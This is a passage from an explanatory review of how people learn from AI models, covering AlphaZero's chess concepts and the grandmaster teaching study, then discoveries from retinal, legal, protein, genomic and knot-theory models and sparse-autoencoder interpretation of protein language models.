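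where πₜ(x) and πₛ(x) are the move probabilities that teacher and student give for position x. The KL divergence is zero if the two lists of probabilities match, and it grows as they differ. Afterwards they counted how often the student chose the teacher's move in prototypes it had not seen.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students performed as well on those concepts as AlphaZero did after a further 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Schut and colleagues report that their method of choosing the student eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

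Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. If each set of prototypes taught one concept, most of the benefit should have appeared in positions that involve that concept. The benefit on random positions suggests that the prototypes also taught chess in general better than random positions did, perhaps because they came from positions where AlphaZero's choice of move changed late in training. The researchers had found those positions without looking at any activations.

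A student network also has the same architecture as its teacher and an early version of the same weights, so it may represent the board in similar terms. People don't represent the board that way, so a concept that the student learns in 50 passes could still mean nothing to a grandmaster.

### How the researchers judged novelty

The researchers next needed evidence that the remaining concepts were new to people. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, ran both sets through AlphaZero's network, and computed the rank of the activations in several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in which a set of activations varies. For example, if one unit's activation were always twice another's, the two units together would add only one direction.

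| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the board) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games produced 412 (about 5 per cent) more directions than human games. Schut and colleagues treat this number, the rank, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and they looked for new concepts in layers 19 and 23, where the gap was largest. They say greater variety in the board positions is unlikely to explain the gap, because the input has a slightly lower rank for AlphaZero's games.

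The comparison supports the claim that AlphaZero's games contain kinds of positions, as its network represents them, that are missing from this sample of human games. It doesn't show that the extra directions are useful knowledge. One position can add one direction, so as few as 412 unusual positions, 2.4 per cent of the sample, could account for the whole gap. The rank of the input is also a crude measure of variety, because it mostly doesn't reflect how the pieces combine. It would help to know how much the rank differs between two random samples of human games. Grandmasters may also understand a kind of position well even if it never occurs in their games, because they may avoid it or their opponents may not allow it.

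The researchers used the same activations to score each concept. They extracted a set of basis vectors from the human games, uʰ, and another from AlphaZero's games, uᵃ, and checked which set could rebuild the concept vector v more accurately:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The numbers β and γ are the best weights for combining k basis vectors from each set. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of a thousand candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 both.

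This second filter seems fairly easy to pass. The candidates came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so a basis from those games would probably fit them better even if the ideas were familiar. The grandmasters' reactions are more direct evidence of novelty. They called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural", though they also recognised the ideas the moves combined.

### The bishop move to g5

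In one puzzle, the grandmaster had to choose White's ninth move and played 9.Be3, which develops the bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5. Black attacks the bishop with the pawn move 9...h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 anyway. Each side has made one extra move, so the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

In AlphaZero's line, Black castles. White's knight takes a knight on d4, a pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black's other knight moves to g4, which opens a line from Black's bishop to the queen. White leaves the queen to be taken and captures the knight with 13.hxg4. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. On the scale that beginners learn, White has given up nine points for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth seven. White still stands better because Black's king is so exposed with the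 pawn on h6, but would be lost if the pawn were on h7.

Anyone with an engine could discover the importance of the h-pawn by moving it back to h7 and looking at the new evaluation, as the Lichess post does. The post adds a simpler reason for provoking the pawn, which is that Black's usual plan of advancing the f-pawn becomes less effective. So the reasons for the move come from outputs, and the internals contributed the claim that this puzzle and certain others share a concept.

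It is hard to say what the puzzles for this concept share. In another one, AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2 and, five moves later, gives up the pawn in front of its own king to open lines. Schut and colleagues observe that in both puzzles a quiet move improves White's pieces and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. They concede that the common element may not be clear and that their description may not fully capture the concept. Their graph of how the discovered vectors relate to known concepts connects this one with gaining space and recapturing pieces, which is too vague to help a player choose a move.

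The Lichess blogger doubts that the grandmasters were missing a concept. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses, and Schut and colleagues agree that the general idea is not new. A player may see 9.Bg5 but reject it because he overlooks 13.hxg4, or because weighing two known ideas against each other is harder than finding them. If so, AlphaZero's advantage in this puzzle comes mostly from calculation, which the researchers didn't want to count as superhuman knowledge.

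### Three rounds of puzzles

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept in each round. In the first round, the players wrote down the move they would play and their reasoning. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third rounds. According to the preprint, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first round, one for the second and two for the third. A player with twelve puzzles per round therefore had about ten minutes to solve each one and five to study its solution.

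An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the preprint, the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This rule reduces the problem of lucky guesses, but someone had to judge the reasoning. A judge who knows which round an answer came from could grade one round more generously.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
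| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The changes here are calculated from the puzzle counts. The article gives 6 points for the fourth grandmaster, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from solving 25 per cent of the puzzles to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

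Schut and colleagues calculate an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The average is right, since eleven extra puzzles over thirteen concepts is 0.85, but the standard error seems too small. Players solve whole puzzles, so each of the eight improvements and two declines was at least one puzzle. The least spread-out gains that fit these figures are five concepts at +2, three at +1, three at 0 and two at −1, which give a standard error of 0.32. The researchers may have calculated theirs differently, but nobody else can check because they have not released the individual answers, citing the players' privacy.

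The gain probably wasn't due to chance alone, but the evidence is much weaker than 0.12 suggests. If both declines were one puzzle each, the standard error is between 0.32 and 0.39, and the average gain is more than twice that. If one decline was two puzzles, the standard error could be as high as 0.46, and the gain would be less than twice that. The total also depends heavily on the first grandmaster. The others went from 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, a rise of 16 percentage points with a standard error of about 11 if every puzzle is treated as independent.

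### What could explain the improvement

In the abstract, Schut and colleagues call their experiment a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept. They mention several limitations, including the small number of players, the varying difficulty of the puzzles, and the possibility that some players overthought their answers. Because the researchers divided the puzzles at random, differences in difficulty should not systematically favour either round, but with four puzzles per concept, these differences add a lot of noise.

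Priming is a more serious problem, because it would raise the scores in the third round even with an unlimited number of puzzles. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might look for stranger moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but say that world-class players routinely search for non-obvious ideas and are arguably harder to prime than weaker players.

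That reply seems only partly convincing. The players could look for surprising moves from the start but could not know how often those moves would be right. Suppose a player considers one natural move and two odd ones in each of twelve puzzles, and one of the odd moves is always correct. A player who trusts the natural move solves none, but after learning only that AlphaZero's puzzles never have natural answers, the same player could guess between the odd moves and pick the right one in six puzzles on average. The first grandmaster's score rose from zero to five. The rule about reasoning would disallow some of these guesses, although a grandmaster who knows that a move is probably right can often work out why.

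The players might also have learned about AlphaZero in general. Schut and colleagues suggest that it puts less emphasis on the value of pieces than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. A player who absorbed these two tendencies would do better on many of the puzzles. That player would have learned something from a superhuman system, but Sadler and Regan's readers could learn such things from published games.

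### What the internals contributed

Researchers used AlphaZero's internal representations to choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters saw only outputs: positions, moves and lines of play. They did not see vectors, activations or labels showing which puzzles shared a concept.

| Step | What the researchers used | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing positions | The preferred moves of two versions | Output |
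| Finding better and worse lines | Search trees | Output |
| Finding concept vectors | Activations along both lines | Internal |
| Finding prototypes | Search trees and activations | Internal |
| Testing teachability | An earlier version's weights, which they retrained | Internal |
| Testing novelty | Activations for AlphaZero's and human games | Internal |
| Teaching grandmasters | Positions and AlphaZero's continuations | Output |

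The internals could have helped by leading the researchers to more instructive positions or by letting them group positions that teach the same thing. Grouping should help a student generalise, which is why coaches give out puzzles by theme. But a coach normally names the theme, and the grandmasters had to notice any connection themselves.

The student networks provide some evidence that the concept vectors mattered. Schut and colleagues state that prototypes found with a random vector rather than a concept vector would not have improved a student's play, and the preprint's appendix includes a random-vector baseline. This is a better comparison than random positions because it changes only the vector. But it applies only to the student networks, which began with far less chess knowledge than any grandmaster.

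### The missing control group

The grandmaster experiment had no comparison condition. The most informative one would use positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagree, which is also where the grandmasters' puzzles came from, according to the preprint. A control group could study equally difficult positions picked at random from this pool, with AlphaZero's continuations and the same amount of time. Both groups would then solve the same new concept puzzles. Priming, practice and familiarity with AlphaZero's style would affect both groups about equally, so a better score for the concept group would be evidence that the activations had helped.

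To match the difficulty of the first and final tests, researchers could give all the candidate positions to a separate panel of strong players and pair those that similar numbers solve. They could also swap the two sets of puzzles for half the players. In the original experiment, each grandmaster worked on different concepts, so no puzzle was tried by both a player who had been taught its concept and one who hadn't.

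Such a study could be fairly small. Suppose players taught from concept prototypes solve 47 per cent of the final puzzles and the control group solves 25 per cent, as if it had learned nothing. If each player attempts twelve puzzles, about six players per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level. If the control group solves 37 per cent, because disagreement positions are good lessons in themselves, each group would need about 32 players. These figures treat every puzzle as independent, so the study would actually need somewhat more players. A study with 64 players would have to recruit beyond world champions. There are many hundreds of grandmasters, but Schut and colleagues say that a different pool of players might need a different way of teaching.

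In a more ambitious control, a coach would choose the lessons using only an engine's outputs. If the concept behind 9.Bg5 is a quiet move that prepares a sacrifice, the coach could have the engine search for positions where the best move is neither a capture nor a check and the main line gives up material later. The control group could also query the engine freely. The grandmasters in the experiment saw only fixed lines, whereas Go professionals improved most clearly once they could enter their own moves. Schut and colleagues propose letting future participants play a move and see AlphaZero's reply.

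Part of this work is possible without DeepMind's help, because the researchers published all the prototypes (the chess puzzles) they used with the grandmasters. Anyone who knew which round each puzzle came from could give the puzzles to other strong players without any teaching. If those players also did much better on the third-round puzzles, easier puzzles would be enough to explain the grandmasters' improvement.

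### Later work, up to October 2026

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the grandmaster experiment. Other researchers nevertheless cite its result with fewer reservations than the original paper expressed. Lin and colleagues, for example, list it as a study that identified machine-specific concepts transferable to humans. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* notes a different limitation, that the analysis covered only standard chess positions.

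One follow-up, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), applies the comparison of better and worse lines to Leela Chess Zero. Instead of solving a separate optimisation problem for each vector, it uses a sparse autoencoder to pick out features that differ between the two lines, then sorts the features into a taxonomy. The paper offers a way to find and interpret strategic concepts but does not establish whether players can learn from them.

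In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) come closer to the missing control by looking for chess concepts without reading an engine's internals. They use 200,000 positions that Stockfish has evaluated, half of them clearly better for the player to move and half clearly worse. A language model proposes motifs, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any position. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of the better positions and 5.5 per cent of the worse ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. They keep a motif if its gap is more than one point and it doesn't largely duplicate a stronger one. To explain a particular move, they select motifs that tend to be true after that move and false after the alternative.

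Press and Golubev then test whether an explanation still holds in positions that the language model hasn't seen. Some of these come from lines that begin with the good move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. They look much like the successful positions, so they expose explanations that depend on an accidental detail, such as a pawn on d6. An explanation's score is its accuracy on whichever of the three groups of positions it handles worst. When the researchers simply asked Anthropic's model Fable 5 for explanations, the average score was 3 per cent. With their method it was 30 per cent, which was the highest score among the eight models they tested but still low.

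Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation, without knowing which was which, and preferred those from the new method in 60 per cent of 232 responses. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49 to 71 per cent, so the preference could be due to chance. The players did not take a test afterwards, so this study can't show that they learned from the explanations either.

Press and Golubev's motifs are explicit rules that a player can read, but many of them are old ideas, such as having an extra pawn, two bishops or a dangerous passed pawn. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, found moves that surprised world champions, but nobody has stated the rule behind them. A language model could try to write such a rule for AlphaZero's published prototypes, and researchers could test the rule on positions the model had not been given. If a short rule based only on the board and the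 engine's lines picked out the same positions as a concept vector, later students could learn the concept without access to the network.

Kim, the senior author of the grandmaster study, and colleagues suggest applying their idea of a conversational teacher to AlphaZero. A tutor built on a language model would question a player and set puzzles just beyond the player's level. It could make up a word for a concept that has no name, so that the two could refer to it while discussing examples. This is so far only a proposal. A trial would need a comparison group taught by the same tutor with positions chosen from AlphaZero's outputs, because a patient tutor that adapts to each student can improve people's chess even with ordinary material.

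## Scientific models studied from outside: discoveries made from predictions

A grandmaster who studies AlphaZero's moves already knows a great deal about chess, but scientists sometimes have to learn from a model that predicts something no expert can. In 2017 researchers at Google reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors could not do this and knew of no difference between men's and women's retinas to look for.

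Such a result shows that the photograph contains information about the patient's sex, but not what that information is. To find out, scientists can first check that the model predicts new cases better than all the known factors combined, since otherwise it may only be using those factors. They then vary the input, such as by altering an image or swapping one letter of a genetic sequence, and watch how the prediction changes until somebody can put the difference into words. Other people then measure the named factor in fresh cases, or an experiment changes it directly. The fresh cases should come from a different source, because a model's success can depend on a coincidence in the original data. If one clinic treated mostly men and had an unusual camera, a network could learn to predict sex by recognising the camera.

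### Men's and women's retinas

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on 12,026 patients from a British health study and 999 from an American eye-screening service. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups, meaning that they gave a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. In the British group, the networks' age predictions were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age.

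The researchers trained smaller networks that weight each region of the image, to map where the information lay. Ophthalmologists judged 100 images for each prediction without knowing what the network was predicting. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and those for age, smoking and systolic blood pressure highlighted blood vessels. But the maps came from less accurate networks than the one that scored 0.97. They also show only location, so a doctor who looks at the optic disc still has to work out whether its size, shape or colour matters.

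Later studies pointed to other parts of the eye. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot et al., 2021) reported a model with an AUC of 0.93. On 252 photographs from an eye hospital, its accuracy was 85.4 per cent for healthy eyes but only 69.4 per cent for eyes with disease at the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. This suggests that the model relies on the fovea, although a diseased eye may differ elsewhere too. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) found that, in patients with diabetic eye disease, heat maps highlighted the area around the fovea in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The paper presents this only as a hypothesis.

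Another group needed no access to any network and started from features that doctors could already measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes how they combined the colour around the optic disc, the shape of the disc and the course of the vessels in a simple statistical model, which reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's retinas were greener and bluer, with a more oval disc and one of the main arteries closer to the fovea. In a letter about this work, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the AUC of 0.97. Korot and colleagues came close a year later, but they trained on photographs from the same British study.

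In a 2023 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues taught ophthalmologists to tell men's retinas from women's using features found with a neural network. The researchers looked at visualisations of what the network relied on and wrote down 14 possible differences between the sexes. Nine of these held up on a second set of photographs, and five of the nine held up again on a third. In men's eyes, the vessels were longer, had more nodes and branches and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. Before training, the 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise, but after learning the features, the ophthalmologists did significantly better.

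People can therefore learn to see at least part of what the network uses. It is less clear that they needed the visualisations, because the darker area around the disc fits the colour difference that the other group had found by measuring familiar features. Researchers could test whether the visualisations helped by comparing doctors who learn the five features with doctors who spend the same time guessing from photographs and hearing whether they were right. Training the second set of doctors wouldn't require a network, because medical records give each patient's sex.

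### What in a face influences a judge

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied how judges decide whether to jail defendants awaiting trial. By law, judges should base this decision on the defendant's risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's police photograph alone. The photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that their models could predict. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of predicted detention risk 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. The network predicts judges' decisions, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim that faces reveal how defendants will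 behave.

Known factors explained only 22.3 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions. These factors were age, gender, race, skin colour and four impressions that psychologists study, such as trustworthiness. Controlling for them hardly reduced how well the network predicted judges' decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan also paid people to guess which defendants the judge would jail. These guesses were slightly better than chance, and the network remained highly predictive after controlling for them.

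To find the missing factor, Ludwig and Mullainathan altered each defendant's photograph to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention as much as possible while changing little else. This produced pairs of artificial faces that were nearly identical except for whatever moved the prediction. Comparing real photographs with high and low predictions would not have isolated the factor, because real faces differ in too many ways. Suppose there are 50 irrelevant differences, each equally likely to match or contradict the network's prediction in any pair of faces. After ten pairs, two or three of them will by chance have matched it at least eight times.

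To avoid reading their own ideas into the pairs of faces, the researchers had online participants interpret them. Participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of detention, learned whether they were right, and earned money for correct answers. Their accuracy quickly rose from modestly above 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. Many then described the same difference between the faces, which the researchers call being "well-groomed". Other participants rated real police photographs for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then made new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants consistently named a second feature, a heavy or wide face.

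Both features also predict whom judges detain. The detention rate is 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for defendants with the heaviest faces than for those with the lightest. People working in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature.

It is still uncertain whether these features affect judges' decisions. In a laboratory experiment, participants played the judge and saw criminal records paired with faces that the researchers had randomly altered. Participants were more likely to detain people who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. This is good evidence that the features affected the participants' decisions, but real judges have training, see defendants in person and have more information.

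The study is a stronger example of learning from outputs than most of the work on chess. Participants could predict the network's answers, which showed that they had learned something, and independent raters confirmed the features on real photographs. The procedure, which did not require anyone to interpret the network's activations, also worked a second time with the first feature held constant.

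### Swapping one letter at a time in proteins

Perturbation is easier when the input consists of letters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, with 20 common kinds, and biologists write it as a string of letters. Protein language models learn to fill in missing letters in millions of these strings. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch when the protein folds, and if one changes during evolution, the other often changes to compensate. A model that has learned such a pattern should change its prediction for one position when someone alters the other.

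In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024), Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues used this idea to study ESM-2, a model with three billion parameters. They replaced each amino acid in turn with each of the 20 kinds and recorded how the model's scores changed at every position. For a protein of length L, the result is a table with L × 20 × L × 20 entries, which they call the categorical Jacobian. A protein of 300 amino acids requires 5,700 altered sequences. They used the largest effects to predict which amino acids touch.

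On 1,431 proteins, an average of 80 per cent of the top predictions for distant pairs made from the model's outputs were correct. A standard statistical method that compares related proteins got 67 per cent right, and a third method, which reads the model's internal attention tables, got 87 per cent. This is one of the few direct comparisons between outputs and internals, but it is uneven because the third method also learned from proteins whose contacts were already known. Those examples may explain its 7-point advantage.

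Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ESM-2 had learned the physics of folding. They used 18 protein variants that lack part of a normally folded region. In reality, these variants probably often fail to fold, yet a structure predictor built on ESM-2 gave many of them almost the same shape as the complete protein, with water-repelling parts exposed where the missing piece should have been. The researchers then hid most of a protein and revealed it gradually. In one case, the model did not predict the contact between two distant helices when 13 amino acids were visible on the outer side of each, but predicted it in full at 14. They conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of short segments and looks them up. Biologists are therefore unlikely to learn new laws of folding from this model.

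### Four new RNA structures

Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, applied a similar method to genomes, whose sequences use the four letters A, C, G and T. They changed the letter at position i and measured the effect on the model's prediction at position j:

e(i, j) = max | log₂ ( odds of letter k at j after the change / odds before ) |

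The maximum is over the possible changes at position i and the four letters k at position j. Suppose a model gives the letter A at position 72 a probability of 90 per cent, and changing the letter at position 1 lowers this to 10 per cent. The odds fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81, so the dependency is at least log₂ 81, or about 6.3. A complete map of a 1,000-letter sequence requires 3,000 changes.

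Biologists can recognise several patterns in these maps. A solid block on the diagonal usually marks a site where a protein binds to DNA to control a gene, since changing any letter can ruin the site. In yeast, these blocks identified letters in such sites about as well as sequence patterns from binding experiments, although the model had not been trained on binding data. A line perpendicular to the diagonal marks two stretches that pair with each other in reverse order, which happens when a strand of RNA folds back on itself.

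The researchers then searched the regions just before genes in the bacterium *E. coli* for those with no known structure whose maps showed at least two such folds. They found four previously unreported structures. To test them, they treated living bacteria with a chemical that marks the letters A and C when they are unpaired, and the marks agreed with the predicted folds. In related sequences, the paired letters also changed together. The chemical test is more independent evidence, because the language model learned from evolutionary patterns.

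This discovery came from a model's outputs and was confirmed in the laboratory, but biologists learned four structures rather than a new rule. They could read the maps because they already knew how RNA letters pair, much as John Nunn could interpret an endgame database because he already understood barriers and zugzwang. The experiment does not show what the four structures do in the cell.

The maps can also mislead people. Some genomic models process DNA six letters at a time, and their maps contain blocks of six that reflect this design rather than biology. Models trained only on human DNA learned almost nothing about the structure of a common kind of human RNA, while models trained on many species did better, even when trained without human DNA.

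Access to the internals may improve this kind of map. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (2026) changes the lists of numbers that represent each letter inside a model, instead of the letters themselves, and reports a clearer signal on RNA models than the categorical Jacobian gives. Both methods are used to find which positions depend on each other, so the benefit here is less noise.

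### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, researchers can test a pattern by proving it. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between two ways of describing knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians can use algebra to compute a whole number for each knot, called its signature, σ. For most knots, the surrounding space also has a natural curved geometry, with a volume and other measurements. Nobody knew of a connection between this geometry and the signature.

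The researchers trained a small network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It was right for 78 per cent of new knots, compared with 25 per cent for a simple baseline. Signatures are always even, and no error was larger than 2, so every wrong answer was the next possible value up or down. To find out which measurements mattered, they calculated

rᵢ = average over all knots of | ∂L / ∂xᵢ |

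where xᵢ is one measurement and L is the network's prediction error. Three measurements stood out, and a new network that received only those three was just as accurate.

All three describe a tube around the knot. Mathematicians can cut the tube's surface open and flatten it into a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes once around it. If λ lies along the horizontal axis, μ is a complex number with a horizontal and a vertical part. The mathematicians combined the measurements into a new quantity, the natural slope:

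slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope is zero for a rectangle and moves further from zero as the parallelogram leans more. For the knot 12a52, λ is 27.7228 and μ is −1.2838 + 0.5145i, which gives a slope of −18.6, compared with −16 for twice its signature of −8. A linear model that used only the slope matched the original network's accuracy of 78 per cent.

The mathematicians first conjectured that 2σ and the slope differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the volume, plus a constant. Large samples of knots supported this, but it is false. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, show why. If someone takes three strands of a suitable knot that run in the same direction and gives them q full twists, the slope changes by about −9q and 2σ by about −8q. The gap therefore grows with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed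 limit. The theorem they eventually proved is

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol · inj⁻³

where c is a constant and inj, the injectivity radius, becomes small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. Heavy twisting creates such a loop, so the bound becomes looser exactly where it needs to. The network had learned a pattern in typical knots, and mathematicians had to find the exceptions and the reason. Their proof builds a surface whose edge follows the slope and uses an older theorem to compute the signature from it. The proof never mentions the network, and *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that it therefore doesn't matter for the theorem's justification that nobody can see how the network works.

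Some critics think the network's contribution was small. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), a review of the work, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough for the knot result. He may be right, since the final relation is a straight line. But fitting a straight line to the original measurements would not have revealed it, because someone had to think of dividing λ by μ. The network narrowed the search to three measurements, and the mathematicians then found the relation by plotting the data.

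### Did the knot result depend on access to the weights?

The researchers calculated rᵢ from gradients, which a student without the weights can estimate by querying the network. For a million knots with 30 measurements each, that would take about 31 million queries. The network is small enough that an ordinary computer could answer them in minutes.

The knot result belongs with discoveries from outputs, because it can be reached without looking inside the network. If the network returned only its most likely signature, without probabilities, the student could shuffle one measurement among the knots and see how far accuracy falls. Davies, Veličković and colleagues mention alternatives to gradients, such as hiding a measurement or adding measurements one at a time. They confirmed their choice of three measurements by training a new network on them, which required data and computing time but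 not access to the original network's internals.

Gradients save much more work when the input is large. In the same paper, the researchers studied a problem about symmetry in which each input is a network of points and links. The largest has more than 360,000 points, so testing each one separately would have been very slow. Gradients showed which points mattered, and certain links turned up among them unusually often. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each input into two parts and to a formula, which they proved. They also conjectured a more general version and checked it on about three million cases. If true, it would settle a 40-year-old problem for this family of symmetries. Davis accepts that deep learning played a much larger role in this result, though he sees it as similar to what experimental mathematicians had done for decades.

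Photographs pose the same difficulty because a colour image of 300 by 300 pixels contains 270,000 numbers. Estimating one gradient therefore takes about 270,000 queries, and morphing a face requires a new gradient at every step. A researcher without the weights could reduce the number of queries by using a separate image generator, which describes a face with far fewer numbers, and changing those numbers instead of the pixels.

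For sequences of letters, however, gradients are a worse tool than queries. An amino acid can't change by a tiny amount, and Zhang and colleagues found that small changes to the numbers encoding one barely affected ESM-2's output. Larger changes worked better, and replacing the amino acid altogether worked best. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also got weaker results from gradients than from swapping letters.

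### Predictions that nobody can yet explain

Researchers often cannot identify the features behind a network's predictions. For diastolic blood pressure, Poplin and colleagues' maps highlighted no particular part of the retina, although the network explained about a third of the variation between patients. The maps for body mass index were just as vague, but the network explained only 13 per cent of that variation, so there was less to find. Even for sex, the features that people have named predict much less accurately than the network, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.97, though the two figures come from different groups of patients.

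Tomaz da Silva and colleagues found regions of the yeast mitochondrial genome, the separate DNA of the cell's energy-producing parts, where many letters depend strongly on one another. They do not know what these patterns mean. The patterns could reflect unknown biology or a quirk of the model. Swapping more letters may not show which, but an experiment on the yeast itself could.

One result in knot theory is only partly explained. *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning* (Grünbaum, 2022) describes how Jejjala, Kar and Parrikar trained a network to predict a knot's volume with high precision from its Jones polynomial, an algebraic expression. Jessica Craven, Jejjala and Kar later traced the predictions back through the network's layers to see which inputs mattered. This study of the network's internals led them to a short formula that gives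 the volume with an average error of less than 3 per cent. Unlike the result about the slope of a knot, the formula came without a theorem bounding its error.

Economists face the same problem on a larger scale. According to slides from a 2026 conference of the NBER, an American economics research organisation, machine learning predicts better than the best economic theories in many structured settings. The slides raise the question of what signal the algorithms use that researchers have missed. Even a very accurate model may fail in a new market or under a new law, where an economist with the right theory could still make a prediction.

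## Scientific models studied from inside: what has been found since 2024

When nobody knows why a model predicts well, scientists can look for the reason in its activations. Since late 2024, they have done this mainly by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from models of proteins and DNA. If an SAE feature matches nothing biologists have named, researchers still have to find out whether the pattern is new and whether it exists outside the model.

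### How a feature becomes a hypothesis

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied a version of the protein language model ESM-2 with 8 million parameters, far smaller than the version that Zhang and colleagues had examined by swapping amino acids. They ran 5 million protein sequences through it and recorded the activations for the amino acids. Each of the model's six layers has 320 units. The SAE approximates the list of 320 activations, x, as

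x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The sum runs over 10,240 features, but for any one amino acid almost all of them are zero.

Simon and Zou then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators have marked the parts of proteins whose role they know, such as the places where a protein binds a metal. For each pairing of a feature with one of 433 kinds of label, they calculated

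F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on labelled amino acids. Recall is the share of the labelled material that the feature activates on.

One feature activated on only two amino acids in each of 45 tyrosine recombinases, which are enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Both always fell inside the labelled region, so precision was perfect. But that region is hundreds of amino acids long, so recall measured per amino acid is 0.011 and the F1 score is about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a region as found if the feature activated anywhere in it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1. This suits features narrower than the labels, but it also makes matching easier. To count as a match, a feature had to score above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins.

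Fewer than a fifth of the features matched a Swiss-Prot label. The rest are candidates for new biology, but many may instead correspond to known patterns that Swiss-Prot doesn't label, or mix several patterns. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) say that such mixing is common, and they reduce it by giving the SAE known labels during training. This makes the features easier to interpret, but it probably also draws them towards biology that people have already described, which limits discovery as a labelled probe does.

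Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe 1,200 of the features, including many without a match. The model received examples of proteins that activate a feature strongly, weakly or not at all, along with their database records, and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. Biologists can use a description that passes this test to learn what the feature responds to, but they need an experiment to find out whether the pattern does anything in a cell.

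### Known biology, missing labels and untested sites

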